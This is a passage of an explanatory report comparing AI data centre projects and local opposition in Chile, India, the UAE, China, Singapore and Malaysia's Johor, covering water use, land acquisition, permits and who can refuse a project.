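Governments in Asia, the Gulf and Latin America mostly promote AI data centres as economic development. Residents' power to object varies by country. One Chilean resident was able to keep a lawsuit going, while people in Abu Dhabi can do almost nothing. English residents, by comparison, can lobby the ministers who overrule their councils. Singapore and neighbouring Malaysia provide the best evidence on whether a national pause moves construction to another country.

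### Google in Cerrillos, Chile

Cerrillos is a district of about 80,000 people in Santiago, Chile. In February 2020 officials approved a $200 million Google data centre there that could take 169 litres of groundwater a second, according to *Solicitan a CIDH pedir explicaciones a Chile por cambiar regulaciones* (Roa Núñez, 2026). The city was in a long drought, and the permit allowed more than 14 times the water that Google's existing Santiago data centre used, according to TIME's *Tania Rodríguez*.

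Some opponents exaggerated even this. García Domínguez (2025), in *Los centros de datos como centros de conflictos*, repeats a claim that the site would use as much water in a day as the district's homes use in a year. The permit allowed:

169 litres × 86,400 seconds ≈ 14.6 million litres a day

14.6 million litres ÷ 80,000 people ≈ 180 litres per person per day

That is roughly what a person uses at home in a day, so the site could have matched the homes' daily use, not their yearly use. That was still a lot of water to take from an aquifer that the government had closed to new extraction. Google had bought existing water rights, but if nobody had been using them, the data centre would have added to the strain on the aquifer.

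Residents formed a group called Mosacat and got a question about the data centre into a non-binding local referendum, in which the largest share of voters opposed the project. Tania Rodríguez, a founder of the group, told TIME that this was the turning point in their negotiations with Google. In February 2022 the company proposed air cooling. The municipality and 13 residents then dropped their legal challenge, but one resident continued it, according to Climate Case Chart's *Municipality of Cerrillos Google Data Center v. Evaluation Commission*.

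Reuters' *Chile partially pulls Google data center permit, seeks tougher environmental checks* (2024) reported that a Chilean environmental court partly reversed the permit for Google's data centre in February 2024 because officials had not considered climate change. Knobloch's *Potential environmental impact* reports that Google gave up the original project that September and said it would start again with air cooling.

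Chile changed its environmental review rules in January 2026. On 20 January, officials published a guide to how review applies to data centres, which the country's National Data Centre Plan for 2024–2030 had promised, according to Carey's *Dirección Ejecutiva del SEA publica criterio de evaluación* (2026). The next day, the government published a decree that let a site store far more fuel without a review and exempted power lines of up to two kilometres. On 16 October 2026, the environmental assessment service decided that Google's new design for its Cerrillos data centre needed no review, according to OhMyGeek!'s *Google evita la evaluación ambiental de su nuevo data center en Cerrillos* (2026).

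| | Original design | 2026 design |
|---|---|---|
| Groundwater for cooling | Up to 169 litres a second | None |
| Diesel stored on site | More than 870 tonnes | 696 tonnes |
| Fuel limit before a review is required | 80 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes |
| Environmental review | Yes, but a court found it inadequate | None |

The new site's 44 diesel generators have a combined capacity of 120 MW. A power plant above 3 MW normally needs a review, but officials did not apply that limit because the generators are only for backup.

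In August 2026 Mosacat and other groups asked the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights to demand an explanation from Chile. They accuse the government of tailoring the decree to data centres. The decree raised four storage limits, so other industries probably benefit too, but fuel storage was one of only two grounds on which data centres had entered the review system. The groups also complain that Google supplied all the evidence for the decision and that nobody else could take part or appeal.

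Both left and right support the change. The decree dates from the term of the left-wing president Gabriel Boric, and the conservative government of José Antonio Kast has since decided to set up a permanent panel to speed up data centre investment. Matías Toledo, the mayor of Puente Alto, on the other side of Santiago, wants a full environmental study of a data centre proposed there. He told reporters he did not want a repeat of Cerrillos, according to CNN Chile's *No queremos que en Puente Alto ocurra lo mismo que en Cerrillos* (2026).

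Mosacat won on water, as opponents of Project Blue did in Tucson, but it lost the review in which it could have raised its other objections. In November it asked the regional government to pay for an independent study of the project's effects, according to El Ciudadano's *Organizaciones denunciaron impactos que tendría data center de Google en Cerrillos* (2026). The group worries about noise, heat and electricity use, all of which air cooling can increase.

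### Google in Visakhapatnam, India

In October 2025 Google and the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh announced a 1 GW AI data centre near Visakhapatnam, part of a $15 billion investment. The state's chief minister, Chandrababu Naidu, called the project a growth engine for India at a ceremony the following April, according to The Business Standard's *Giant data centre over land belonging to Dalits sparking protests*. State officials have forecast about 188,000 direct and indirect jobs. The developer of Saline Township's 1.4 GW campus promised only 450 permanent jobs on site, so nearly all the Indian jobs would have to be in construction or at other businesses.

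The state offered incentives worth about ₹220 billion (roughly $2.5 billion), or about a sixth of Google's investment. They include cheaper land, water and electricity and refunds of state tax. In February 2026 the national government added a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that sell cloud services worldwide from Indian data centres.

The state has increased the land for the project from 480 acres to 601. It allotted the land to three companies owned by Google's partner, the Indian conglomerate Adani, according to The News Minute's *Vizag Google Adani AI data centre*. Some of the land belongs to Dalit families, who are at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy. Many of them received their plots from government programmes, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *India data centre expansion linked to displacement concerns in Dalit communities*. The state has long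 restricted the sale of such land and can take it back for a public purpose. This leaves the families in a much weaker position than Saline's landowners, who wanted to sell and could negotiate a price.

The government raised its compensation from ₹1.7 million to ₹2 million, apparently per acre, and more than 60% of the farmers at one village had consented, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AP Government Starts Paying Farmers Providing Land for Google Data Centre*. At about $22,000 an acre, the village's land would cost:

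309 acres × $22,000 ≈ $7 million

This is about 0.05% of the $15 billion, so the developers could afford to pay much more. The 60% is weak evidence that farmers are content, because Scroll reported that some have said they are under pressure to give up their land.

People in the city are more worried about water. One critic, former senior civil servant E. A. S. Sarma, fears that the data centre will draw on a reservoir that supplies their drinking water, according to Arab News' *Local fears mount as construction begins on Google's India AI hub*. Based on estimates by Han and colleagues, a 1 GW site with evaporative cooling would need 5–25 million gallons on its busiest day. A dry-cooled site would need very little, so water use depends more on the cooling design than on the size of the investment.

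Opponents of Google's $15 billion data centre project in India have gone to court over water and the site's closeness to a wildlife sanctuary, and children have marched with banners reading "We cannot drink DATA", according to Tuoi Tre News' *Google’s $15 billion India data centre project battles water, wildlife concerns* (2026). The state denies that it rushed the approval. Construction was "in full swing" by August 2026, according to Oman Observer's *Google’s $15 billion India data centre project battles water, wildlife concerns* (2026).

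A Hindustan Times article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *India* (2026) describes these protests, and others against an Amazon project in Thane, near Mumbai, as among India's first organised opposition to large data centres. The protests may gain support if the courts force the state to explain its water plans, but for now the state promotes the project, regulates it and buys the land for it.

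### The Abu Dhabi campus

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, during a visit by President Trump. The UAE wants industries that will outlast its oil income. *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025), a page on the Emirati president's website, presents the first part of the campus as a source of economic growth and national development.

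The campus is also part of a deal with Washington. American companies supply the chips and run much of the computing, and in return the UAE will invest in Stargate sites in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*. The deal helps the UAE balance its long-standing alliance with the US against its trade with China, its largest trading partner, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI* points out.

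Khazna, a subsidiary of the Emirati AI company G42, is building the first gigawatt of the planned 5 GW US-UAE AI campus. In December 2025 more than 5,000 workers were on site, and the first 200 MW, 4% of the planned capacity, was due in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). In May 2026 it was still "coming online soon", according to Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon* (2026). Running at 80% of capacity, the full campus would use about 35 TWh a year, roughly a fifth of the electricity the UAE generates now.

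American officials have more power to stop the campus than the people living near it do, because Nvidia needs US export licences to ship the chips. The US government approved a first large batch for G42 in November 2025.

Residents have no local vote on the project, and half the members of the national advisory council are appointees. Protests without official permission are illegal. Nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who can be deported. In July 2024 an Abu Dhabi court sentenced 57 Bangladeshis to prison for demonstrating against their own country's government, though the UAE's president pardoned them two months later. The campus is on desert land and may bother few residents, but the lack of visible opposition is weak evidence of that when protesting is so risky.

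### China moves computing west

China's central government decides which regions should have large data centres. In February 2022 it launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", which designated eight national computing hubs. Four are in or near big cities in the east and south, and Chengdu and Chongqing in the south-west. The other four are in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, which have cheaper land and plenty of electricity. Huawei's site at Horinger is in the Inner Mongolian hub.

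Distance limits which work can move. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip to a data centre 2,000 kilometres away takes at least:

2 × 2,000 km ÷ 200 km per millisecond = 20 milliseconds

That delay hardly matters for training a model or storing old records, but it can be too long for financial trading. The plan therefore keeps the most time-sensitive work in the east.

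Central planning can coordinate data centres with power lines and wind farms, which the United States has struggled to do, because one government can plan all three. But it did not prevent waste in China. Provincial officials competed for projects, and by mid-2025 many data centres were using only 20–30% of their computing capacity. Some had been built for customers who never arrived, much like the speculative requests in American electricity forecasts. Three of the western hubs are also in very dry regions, so the programme can relieve the eastern grid but strain western rivers and aquifers.

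In China, the state owns urban land, and village collectives own most farmland, which the state can take for development. Residents can petition officials or sue over compensation, but they have no independent local council that can refuse a project. Large protests have still occasionally blocked one. In 2007, demonstrators in Xiamen forced a chemical plant to move to a less wealthy area nearby.

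### Singapore's pause and Johor's boom

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019. Data centres used about 7% of its electricity in 2020, according to ITPro's *Why Singapore stopped building data centres*, and the city-state has little land or room for renewable power. It reopened to new projects in July 2022 with a small competition for permission to build, according to Morgan Lewis' *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call* (2026).

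The winners of Singapore's first competition shared about 80 MW and had to meet strict efficiency standards. A second competition, for at least 200 MW, closed on 31 March 2026 and also had demanding sustainability criteria, according to Mallesons' *Singapore launches 200MW Data Centre Call for Application*. Singapore's pause was therefore more the start of rationing than a ban. The government compares projects and chooses those that offer the most for the electricity they use. An American township that considers one application at a time cannot choose this way.

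Much of the demand went to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Johor had one 10 MW data centre in 2021, according to Tech Stories' *S'pore, M'sia just changed the data centre game*. By the first half of 2026 it had 1,110 MW in operation, 602 MW under construction and 2,486 MW planned, according to Business Today's *Singapore's Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026).

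How much of this did Singapore push out? Some construction clearly moved. Bridge Data Centres had planned to expand in Singapore in 2019, but the pause derailed its plans, according to DatacenterDynamics' *After the moratorium*, and it later built in Johor. But Johor's total cannot all be displaced capacity:

1,110 MW + 602 MW + 2,486 MW ≈ 4,200 MW

Singapore has about 1,400 MW of data centres and, even without a pause, could hardly have found the land and electricity for another 4,200 MW. Most of Johor's growth also came after 2022, when the AI boom increased demand everywhere and Chinese companies were looking for places outside China to rent advanced chips. Singapore's limits probably moved hundreds of megawatts directly to Johor and made it the obvious place for much of the rest.

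Moving data centres from Singapore to Johor in Malaysia probably increased emissions. Singapore generates nearly all of its electricity from gas, but Peninsular Malaysia still burns a lot of coal, so generating a unit of electricity there emits nearly twice as much carbon dioxide. Johor supplies the land, water and power for computing that Singaporean customers can use with hardly any delay.

Johor has since become more selective. In November 2025 its authorities said they would favour "higher-tier" data centres, according to EdgeProp's *Johor’s proximity to Singapore remains key*. Tiers usually measure how well a site copes with equipment failures, so a high tier does not guarantee lower water use. Malaysia has also tightened its rules on efficiency, water and renewable energy, which address the problem more directly. By July 2026 the credit-rating company S&P described Malaysia's boom as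 in "reset mode", with strained utilities and a $20 billion funding gap, according to AECVCCI's *Malaysia data centre boom enters ‘reset mode’ as resource, funding realities bite* (2026). Developers refused in Johor could go to Indonesia or Thailand, but they would be farther from Singapore's customers and cables.

### Who gains, and who can refuse?

| Place | Who gains most | Who can stop a project | What objectors have gained |
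|---|---|---|---|
| Cerrillos | Google and its customers | Courts, and officials when a review is required | A design that needs no cooling water |
| Visakhapatnam | The state government, Google and Adani | The state government and courts | Little so far, apart from higher compensation for land |
| Abu Dhabi | Emirati and American companies | The UAE's rulers, and Washington through chip licences | Nothing visible |
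| Western China | Provincial governments and eastern users | Central and provincial officials | Nothing visible |
| Singapore | Companies that win a place | The national government | National limits, though the government set them for its own reasons |
| Johor | Landowners, developers and Singaporean users | State and federal governments | Stricter rules on water and power |

García Domínguez argues that stricter rules in the United States and Europe are also pushing data centres towards Latin America, but the evidence for this is much weaker than for Johor. Google opened its first Chilean data centre in 2015, years before the Dutch and Irish limits. In October 2026, Chile had 36 data centres in operation and 34 planned, according to Belaich (2026), in *Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile*, while developers planned more than 2,400 in the United States. Chile's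 solar power and undersea cables probably explain its growth better. A developer refused in Ireland would be more likely to try Spain or Norway, which are much closer to its customers.
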